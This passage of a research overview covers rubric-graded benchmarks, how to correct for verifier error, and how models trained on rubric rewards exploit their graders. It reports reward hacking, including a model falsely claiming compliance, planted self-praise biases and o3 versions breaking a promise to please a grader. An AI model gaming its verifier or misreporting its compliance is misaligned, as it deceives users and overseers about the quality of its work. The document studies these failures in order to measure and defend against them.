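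GPT-5's score gives a hint about o3-mini's error rates. If o3-mini's errors were independent and its sensitivity on the held-out set were also at least 0.98, nearly all of its disagreements with the experts would be false passes. Its specificity would then be about 0.49 or lower, meaning it would miss at least about half of all violations. This inference is weak because the held-out responses came from other models and errors probably cluster.

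### Correcting the score and its interval

To correct a score properly, a developer needs a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the verifier have graded. The developer uses it to estimate the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, then puts those estimates into the inverted formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues borrow this method from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

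A corrected score is less precise than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the reported rate over n test responses, t is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set has m₁ compliant responses and m₀ flawed ones. Apart from an adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval is t plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Because the variance is divided by J², the interval is much wider when the verifier is poor.

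In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, ordinary intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the bias was small. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

For example, suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 reports a score of 79.5% on 1,645 prompts, and the developer can pay experts to grade 200 responses. The table compares ways the developer could use those grades, with figures calculated from the formula above and its counterparts for the other methods.

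| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score without correction | 79.5% | ±2.0 points |
| Corrected, 100 compliant and 100 flawed responses | 85% | ±7.8 points |
| Corrected, 147 compliant and 53 flawed responses | 85% | ±6.9 points |
| Human grades for 200 random responses, no verifier | 85% | ±4.9 points |
| Human grades and verifier combined (PPI++) | 85% | ±4.0 points |

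The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. Among the corrected versions, the uneven split does better because 85% of responses are truly compliant, so the sensitivity estimate matters more. The split of 147 to 53 follows an allocation rule that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived. In practice a developer can only approximate it, because nobody knows which responses are compliant until an expert has graded them.

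In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the verifier and grade 200 random responses by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same when they tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human grading with the same number of labels. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide.

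Better verifiers or easier tasks can change this. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can beat human grading at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

PPI++, the last method in the table, uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the human pass rate on the labelled responses, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the verifier's pass rates on all the responses and on the labelled ones. When the verifier is poor, the fraction approaches zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades. However, the labelled responses must be a representative sample from the model under test, so each new model needs its own labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction also works when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad responses, so one labelled set could serve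 every model on a leaderboard, but only if the verifier's error rates are the same for each model.

### Why one calibration set can mislead

If the developer measures the verifier's error rates on model A's responses and uses them to correct the scores of both A and B, A's corrected score is 80%, which is right. But B's is (0.785 − 0.20)/0.70, or 83.6%, which is 6.6 points too high. The correction increases B's false lead over A from 2.5 to 3.6 points.

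The uncorrected score for B was too high partly because its extra false passes added 4.6 points. Dividing by J = 0.70 increased those 4.6 points to 6.6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any method that shares calibration across models magnifies a mismatch by this same factor, 1/J.

Fiedler also found the effect in real data. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with known correct answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points.

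| Subject | Judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was ahead, but the uncorrected scores put it well behind and the shared correction even further behind. All those 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead. Using the Rogan–Gladen formula with separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

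The biology judges were unusually bad. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The maths judges had J values between 0.40 and 0.67, which overlap the range of 0.46 to 0.84 that o3-mini's published figures allow on single criteria. The differences in J between the two models' maths answers were also small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the shared correction turned a near tie into a confident lead for Qwen.

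Fiedler therefore recommends that developers report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, along with the difference in J between the models they compare. A large difference is a reason not to share calibration, but a small one does not prove that sharing is safe. The check also requires labels for each model, which reduces the savings.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style and prompt type may change a verifier's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. AdvancedIF's three categories would be natural groups to start with, because a verifier probably makes different mistakes on an 11-turn conversation than on a single message.

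If a developer assumed a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80 for whole prompts, GPT-5's 86.9% on the single-turn category would correct to an impossible 103%. Unless chance variation explains the excess, at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong for GPT-5's responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' method cuts interval limits off at 100%, so readers can miss the problem if a report gives only the final interval.

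### How many prompts are enough

Even a perfect verifier would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible prompts. For a pass rate p on n prompts, the 95% interval is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). On AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts, a score of 78% has an interval of ±2.0 points. ComplexConstraints has only 75 public prompts, so its top score of 40.4% has an interval of about ±11 points.

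Mehta and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 is second with 38.7%, 1.7 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of little more than one prompt. The scores do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts, so they probably average several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between responses, which makes ±11 an upper estimate, but it cannot make up for having only 75 prompts.

The difference between two models' scores has its own interval. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on AdvancedIF, that interval is ±2.9 points if the scores are treated as independent, so GPT-5's 3.2-point lead only just exceeds it. On Mercor's current list, the 1.6-point gap between first and third place would fall within the corresponding interval of about ±2.4 points, though Mercor's four runs per prompt should narrow that interval somewhat.

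When two models answer the same prompts, comparing their verdicts prompt by prompt usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails help determine which is better. Suppose two models each pass about 78% of 1,645 prompts and get different verdicts on a fifth of them. The paired interval for the difference in their pass rates is about ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±2.8 if an analyst ignores the pairing. The paired calculation requires each model's verdict on every prompt, so an analyst can't do it from a leaderboard that lists only percentages.

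None of these intervals accounts for verifier error. In the opening example, using ten times as many prompts would narrow the interval, but the verifier would still report 79.5% for a model with a true rate of 85%.

### When the grader changes

MultiChallenge has 273 multi-turn conversations, each with its own rubric, and its default grader was GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI noted in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that this grader "frequently mis-scores model responses" and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on the samples its staff inspected. OpenAI published percentage scores from both graders, a rare direct comparison on the same benchmark.

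| Model | GPT-4o as grader | o3-mini as grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9 | 52.9 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8 | 50.1 | +6.3 |
| o3-mini | 39.9 | 50.2 | +10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8 | 42.2 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 39.9 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3 | 25.6 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0 | 31.1 | +16.1 |

Every score went up by 5 to 16 points. The 10.5-point gain for GPT-4.1 over GPT-4o advertised in the announcement comes from the default grader. With o3-mini as the grader, the gain is 6.3 points.

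Two pairs of models also changed places. The swap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini means little because they finish a tenth of a point apart, but GPT-4.1 nano went from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead. If each grader's error rates were the same for every model, the order could have changed only by chance. The swing of 10.8 points is about 30 of the 273 conversations, so at least one grader probably had different error rates for the two models. OpenAI did not publish either grader's sensitivity or specificity, so we can't tell how many of the better grader's remaining errors are wrong passes and how many are wrong fails.

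Scores can move even when the verifier's measured quality stays about the same. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested verifiers on 2,464 criteria for investment-banking tasks. When they added general guidance about the field to one verifier's instructions, its F1 on violated criteria barely changed, but the share of criteria it marked as violated rose by 2.2 percentage points. The verifier caught more real violations and also raised more false alarms.

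A small change in the verifier's strictness can have a large effect on the pass rate under the all-criteria rule. If a verifier went from marking 98% of criteria as met to 96%, and the verdicts were independent, the pass rate on rubrics of 7.6 criteria would fall from 86% to 73%.

Verifiers of similar overall quality also differ in which criteria they get wrong. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was stricter than the other two and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Rao and Callison-Burch found that verifiers agreed on wrong answers much more often, but they measured this in cases where one verifier was already confidently wrong.

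A newer or larger verifier isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of two model families on four sets of human judgements. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B gave a robust gain, but no other single step did, including those between successive MiniMax releases.

The evidence on rankings is more reassuring. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, 13 models kept almost the same order when a judge from a different company graded the same outputs (rank correlation 0.989). *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which covers workplace tasks, reports that capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, although the stronger judges gave lower scores. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. *EnterpriseClawBench* advises against mixing scores from different judges on one leaderboard.

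*Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, gives a more mixed result. The rankings of 11 models before and after a change of judge had a correlation of 0.91 on the main accuracy measure, but only 0.66 on the questions that the judge graded. The main measure probably looked more stable because it also includes questions graded by keyword matching, which the change of judge did not affect.

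A high rank correlation is also easy to get when the models differ widely in ability, and it is weak evidence that models next to each other on a leaderboard are in the right order. The best protection is to keep the responses. *FinTrace* released its judge's configuration and prompts, the agents' recorded outputs and the raw scores, so anyone can grade the same work with a different judge.

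## Training a model on rubric scores and how it exploits verifier errors

If a verifier wrongly passes one response in a benchmark, the score rises by a fraction of a point. During training, the same mistake teaches the model to write more responses like that one, so even an occasional mistake can make such responses common.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. With rubrics, the reward comes from the verifier's verdicts. It can be the share of criteria the verifier marks as met, or 1 if the verifier marks every criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't.

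A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a hard prompt and all of them break at least one constraint. The verifier correctly fails 15 but passes one that ends by claiming to have followed every instruction. The group mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the false pass has an advantage of +3.9 and every other response has −0.26. When AdvancedIF is used only for evaluation, the same mistake would raise a model's score by less than a tenth of a point.

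One such mistake probably does little harm. It does more if the verifier repeats it whenever the claim appears, because the model then writes the claim more often and gets more false passes. Random errors don't build up this way, since they favour no particular feature of the response. Many verifier errors are repeatable, as GPT-5 mini's were when it graded the same professional tasks eight times.

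*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the verifier rewards it. Testing the verifier covers only the second condition, so the study also measures how often the starting model produces each pattern. At the scale of its experiments, models produced the patterns too rarely to learn to exploit the verifier, so a flawed verifier doesn't guarantee reward hacking.

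The false-pass rate alone doesn't determine how much hacking training produces. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held that rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrongly accepted answer. Sharing suppressed hacking in some conditions and amplified it in others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward. For example, if four of 16 responses use a successful trick and one truly complies, all five have the same advantage, but the trick receives four times as much reinforcement in total because it appears four times as often.

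An over-lenient verifier is more dangerous in training than an over-strict one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately degraded verifiers and used an exact program to measure the true reward of every response. In every replication, the true reward was lower after training with an over-lenient verifier than with the exact one, and the difference was significant in most. A developer choosing a verifier for training therefore most needs to know its specificity, which is how often it rejects responses that should fail.

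### What RIFL's model learned to do

RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning) trains Llama 4 Maverick on about 10,000 human-written prompts. A generator writes the rubrics in advance. During training, Maverick answers the prompts, and a verifier whose weights stay fixed grades the answers. The reward is 1 only if a response passes every criterion. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting version.

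In early experiments, He and colleagues saw claims of compliance such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" In one example they print, the prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party, written in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. A model trained against the untuned Maverick verifier wrote an invitation with 14. It then wrote that the total was five, and kept rewriting the invitation to meet the limit until the printed text breaks off.

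The model trained against the fine-tuned verifier wrote one clean invitation and nothing else. He and colleagues present this as evidence that the fine-tuned verifier is harder to fool, and the response is clearly more usable. Training against this verifier removed the false claim, but the response still has ten exclamation points, twice the limit. A one-line program would have caught the violation in both responses.

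He et al. also added two guard criteria to every training rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires it to be complete, with no cut-off final sentence. Their example is a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Trained without the guard criteria, the model followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set. Trained with them, it wrote only five jokes.

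Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails any of these criteria gets zero. Suppose a rubric has eight ordinary criteria and two guards, and a boast produces two false passes but causes the response to fail one guard. If the reward were the share of criteria met, the boast would still raise it by 0.1, but under RIFL's rule the response gets no reward.

#### Three ways to compute the reward

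He et al. compared the all-or-nothing reward with a fractional reward (the share of criteria met) and a hybrid that averages the two. The table shows the resulting models' all-criteria pass rates on AdvancedIF, in percent.

| Reward | Single-turn | Carried context | System prompt | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
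| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best overall. He et al. suggest that it pushes the model to satisfy the whole rubric, and that the fractional reward passes on more of the verifier's errors on individual criteria. A simpler reason to expect this result is that AdvancedIF also scores by the all-or-nothing rule.

The hybrid row contains an error. Its three category scores average 52.8, but the reported mean is 55.7, the same as the single-turn score, which looks like a copying mistake. If the category scores are right, the hybrid reward finished last instead of second. The fractional reward also beat the all-or-nothing reward by 8 points on carried context. The comparison appears to rest on one training run per reward, so it is decent evidence for the all-or-nothing reward on this benchmark but weak evidence about the other two.

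The all-or-nothing reward also has a drawback. If every response in a group fails, they all receive 0, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from that prompt. A fractional reward would still distinguish a near miss from a poor attempt.

As a sensible precaution, He and colleagues scored the finished model with o3-mini rather than the verifier it had trained against, so tricks that worked only on the training verifier would not have raised the score. But they left the analysis of false passes during training to future work, so nobody knows how much of RIFL's reward came from verifier errors.

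### Measuring exploitation as training proceeds

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, measured this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. They ran the training twice in each subject with the same settings except for the verifier, which was GPT-4o-mini (weak) in one run and GPT-OSS-120B (strong) in the other.

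Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts on the same rubrics. The panel never affected the reward. The researchers then looked at newly credited criteria, which the training verifier marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

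If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. If even one panel model also credits a criterion, that criterion is not counted as rejected.

| Subject | Weak verifier, start | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, a growing share of the apparent progress was false, reaching well over half in both subjects by the end. The share in medicine also rose by about 25 points when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. With the strong verifier, the share showed no upward trend.

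The rate can rise because true gains become rarer, even if false gains don't increase. If the panel rejects 39 of 100 newly credited criteria early on and 39 of 60 later, the rate goes from 39% to 65% with the same number of wrong credits. The other results do show real harm, though. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at about 0.316.

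The strong verifier's rate of 15% to 21% is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because they require a unanimous panel. But when they compared graders with medical experts on other responses, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, reached a macro-F1 of 80.2, the individual panel models 79.7 to 80.9, and the unanimous panel 80.5. The panel was hardly better than the verifier on that test, so some of the credits counted as wrong may be the panel's mistakes. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3, so the comparison between the two verifiers is more reliable than the exact rates.

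### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the verifier was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. The examples below are invented because the study did not cover instruction following.

| Error | Share of cases | Instruction-following example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The email should propose both a date and a time for the meeting. It proposes only a date. |
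| The verifier fills in something the response leaves unsaid | 34.6% | A fitness coach has to tell injured users to see a doctor. The response only advises taking things slowly. |
| The verifier accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The user wants vegetarian restaurants. The response lists seafood restaurants that serve salads. |

The mix of errors hardly changed over training or between subjects. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that training led the model to produce more of the responses that verifiers already tended to misjudge, rather than to find new flaws in the verifiers.

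Errors on compound criteria look the easiest to prevent, since a rubric writer can split the criteria. The verifier gave credit for partial answers even though its instructions were to return "true" only if a response met every part of a criterion. Splitting has drawbacks, as the scheduling example in the section on writing criteria showed, but there is more reason to split criteria in a rubric used for training than in one used for a benchmark. To prevent the second kind of error, criteria need to specify what the response must state outright. To prevent the third, they need to name the similar answers that do not count.

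### A warning signal that needs no second judge

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the trained model's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap, and calculate it in three steps:

1. Put the rubric in the model's system prompt and have it write ten responses to each test prompt.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to these responses, with the rubric in view and without it.
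3. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model, given only the user's prompt, is already likely to write what it would write if it also had the rubric. If training is working, the gap should shrink towards zero. If the gap stops shrinking while the reward keeps rising, the extra reward probably comes from exploiting the verifier's errors.

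In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training verifier's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked.

The practical benefit was small, however. Across the three model sizes in the medical runs, stopping at the gap's best point left the panel score at most 0.13% below its highest value, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The signal also doesn't identify which criteria the model is exploiting. It may be less informative for instruction following, where the prompt already states most of the rubric's requirements, so revealing the rubric would change the responses less.

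### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a verifier's flaws a model has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known flaw to the verifier. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a planted feature. The researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

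Wang and colleagues tested four features: particular words such as "empower", a rigid three-part format, phrases of blessing or reassurance, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset called VerInstruct and, separately, on HealthBench. They considered hacking to have started at the step when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses.

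The table shows the instruction-following results. Programs grade IFBench, so the planted bonus could not inflate its scores.

| Planted bias | Hacking begins at step | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 31.7 |
| None | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Three-part format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |

Training with the self-praise bonus left the model 9.6 points below the model trained without a planted bias and 8 points below its own score before training. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so the 6-point losses from the other two biases could partly be chance, as could the 1.6-point gain from clean training. The loss from self-praise is too large to dismiss as chance.

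The model began using blessing phrases to exploit the verifier at step 68 on HealthBench, but never did so on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues suggest that such phrases were too rare in instruction-following responses for the model to discover, in the time available, that they raised its score. This fits the two conditions in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* A short pilot run can therefore be misleading. A developer who stopped after 400 steps on VerInstruct would have concluded that the verifier's bias toward self-praise was harmless.

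#### Why some flaws take longer to find

Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On VerInstruct, the odds of finding self-praise in a successful response were about half the odds in an unsuccessful one (odds ratio 0.53), so ordinary training discouraged self-praise at first. The ratio for the planted words was 1.09, so the model kept using them as it learned to do the task, and the bonus then drove their use. Across the six runs with hacking, the hacking generally started later when the ratio was lower.

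The three-part format spread unusually slowly after the model first produced it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. A more capable model would presumably produce the format more reliably, so verifier flaws that are safe with a small model may not be safe with a large one.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of hacking without access to the separate scores. Over the six runs, the better version's estimate was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that inspected a fixed sample of responses failed to detect hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

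CHERRL shows how much a single verifier flaw can damage instruction following when the rest of the reward is sound. It doesn't measure how common such flaws are in real verifiers, because the researchers added the flaws themselves and made the bonus large.

### How well the defences work

**Stronger verifiers** have the best evidence. In medicine, the exploitation rate reached 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier but stayed at or below 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger verifier costs much more to run, and verifying every response is already a major expense in training. A stronger verifier also doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Judges who graded without the rubric still preferred the untrained model.

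Guard criteria take almost no effort to add, and He and colleagues report that theirs fully solved the problem in their experiments. They give examples but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. A guard also covers only tricks that people have already noticed, and it relies on the same fallible verifier. He and colleagues acknowledge that new forms of exploitation may appear as models and verifiers change.

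#### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward less reliably, because that criterion may be hidden. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

On average, dropout leaves the relative advantages unchanged apart from a scale factor, which GRPO removes. It also adds noise, which is greatest for responses that lead their group because of a single criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, a lead that comes from one criterion has four times the variance of an equal lead split evenly across four. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

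They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
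| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, raising the late scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. With this dropout, GPT-4o-mini still credited 37% of the medical criteria and 30% of the science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 40% and 37% without it. In medicine, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse still.

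Runs with and without dropout differ much less in their best scores than in their late scores. A model trained without dropout and stopped at the right moment would have scored 67.5% in science, 10 points more than the late average with dropout. Stopping at the right moment would therefore have helped more than dropout in these runs, but identifying that moment requires a second judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap.

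Sometimes two criteria require nearly the same thing. If each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same exploit. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the results at every model size.

They did not test the method on instruction following, and it may suit RIFL's reward poorly. If the method drops half the criteria at random, a response that breaks one firm requirement but meets all the others would earn the full reward about half the time. A developer would at least want to exempt the guard criteria from being dropped.

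#### Checking single criteria with code

Programs can also grade checkable criteria during training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct answer, and a program compares the value with that answer. A language model judges the remaining criteria.

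The system was tested on responses built to deserve no credit. When a language model made all the decisions, the false-pass rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on adversarial ones. Each group had 250 responses, so the exact differences are uncertain. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit. Hiding the correct answer from the extracting model helped by a similar amount.

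The benefit could be larger for constraints such as the dragon invitation's five exclamation points, which a program can count without a language model extracting anything first. But code makes scoring more reliable only for the criterion it checks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that publicly released models trained on programmatic checks satisfied more constraints afterwards but wrote worse responses. The paper's remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus for responses to which a frozen reference model assigns high probability given the request alone. Models trained with CALIF beat their untrained versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on rubric-based benchmarks, but these comparisons do not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the rest of the training.

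### Models that side with their grader

Each trick above exploits a particular flaw, so a better verifier can remove the reward for it. Training may also teach a model a more general strategy of doing whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training.

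The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one on invented documents stating that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
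|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 points. In a separate example, a late version of the model received a request for an odd number, along with a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

These experiments did not use AdvancedIF or train models on its rubrics, so they don't show that RIFL has the same effect. They do suggest that changing the verifier is a limited defence, because a model that has learned to follow its grader could adapt to the new one. If a rubric exactly matches what the user wants, such a model would score as well as one that follows only the user's instructions.

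## Checking whether a higher score serves the user's intent better

A response can meet every criterion in its rubric and still fail the user, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Mehta and colleagues describe the song request from the first section as a request for a karaoke playlist. Twelve instrumental pieces that were family-friendly, new to the conversation and not by the Beatles would meet all four criteria, but they wouldn't suit karaoke because they have no lyrics.

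The expert could add a criterion requiring every song to have words, but the list might then consist of songs in a language nobody at the party speaks, or twelve versions of the same song. Writing down what a good response should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it could go wrong, so almost any rubric leaves some failures out. These omissions do little harm when a rubric is used only to measure models, because few models would suggest instrumentals for karaoke. They matter more in training, because the model loses no reward for failures that the rubric omits.

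### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in their study of medical and science prompts by comparing responses from the medical model trained against the strong verifier with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. Their panel of three leading models judged each pair both with the rubric and without it, when they saw only the question and the two responses. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

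The same three models judged both times, so differences in the judges' capability can't explain the reversal. When judging without the rubric, the models also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
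| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average response had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they reward. Presence criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, while absence criteria reward it for being free of errors or forbidden content.

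| Type of criterion | Share of the weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those with a standard sentence. Errors lower the total score very little. If the share of absence criteria met had fallen by 30 points instead of 2, the total score would still have risen by about 11 points, compared with the actual 13.5.

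Longer responses also contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. Each claim doesn't seem to have become more likely to be false, since the proportion of false claims had no clear relation to how many presence criteria a response met. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and do not prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

Overall ratings still fell after training with the strong verifier, but by less than with the weak one. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Presumably, verifier errors explain the difference between the two, and flaws in the rubrics explain much of the remaining drop.

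### Missing criteria or the way they add up

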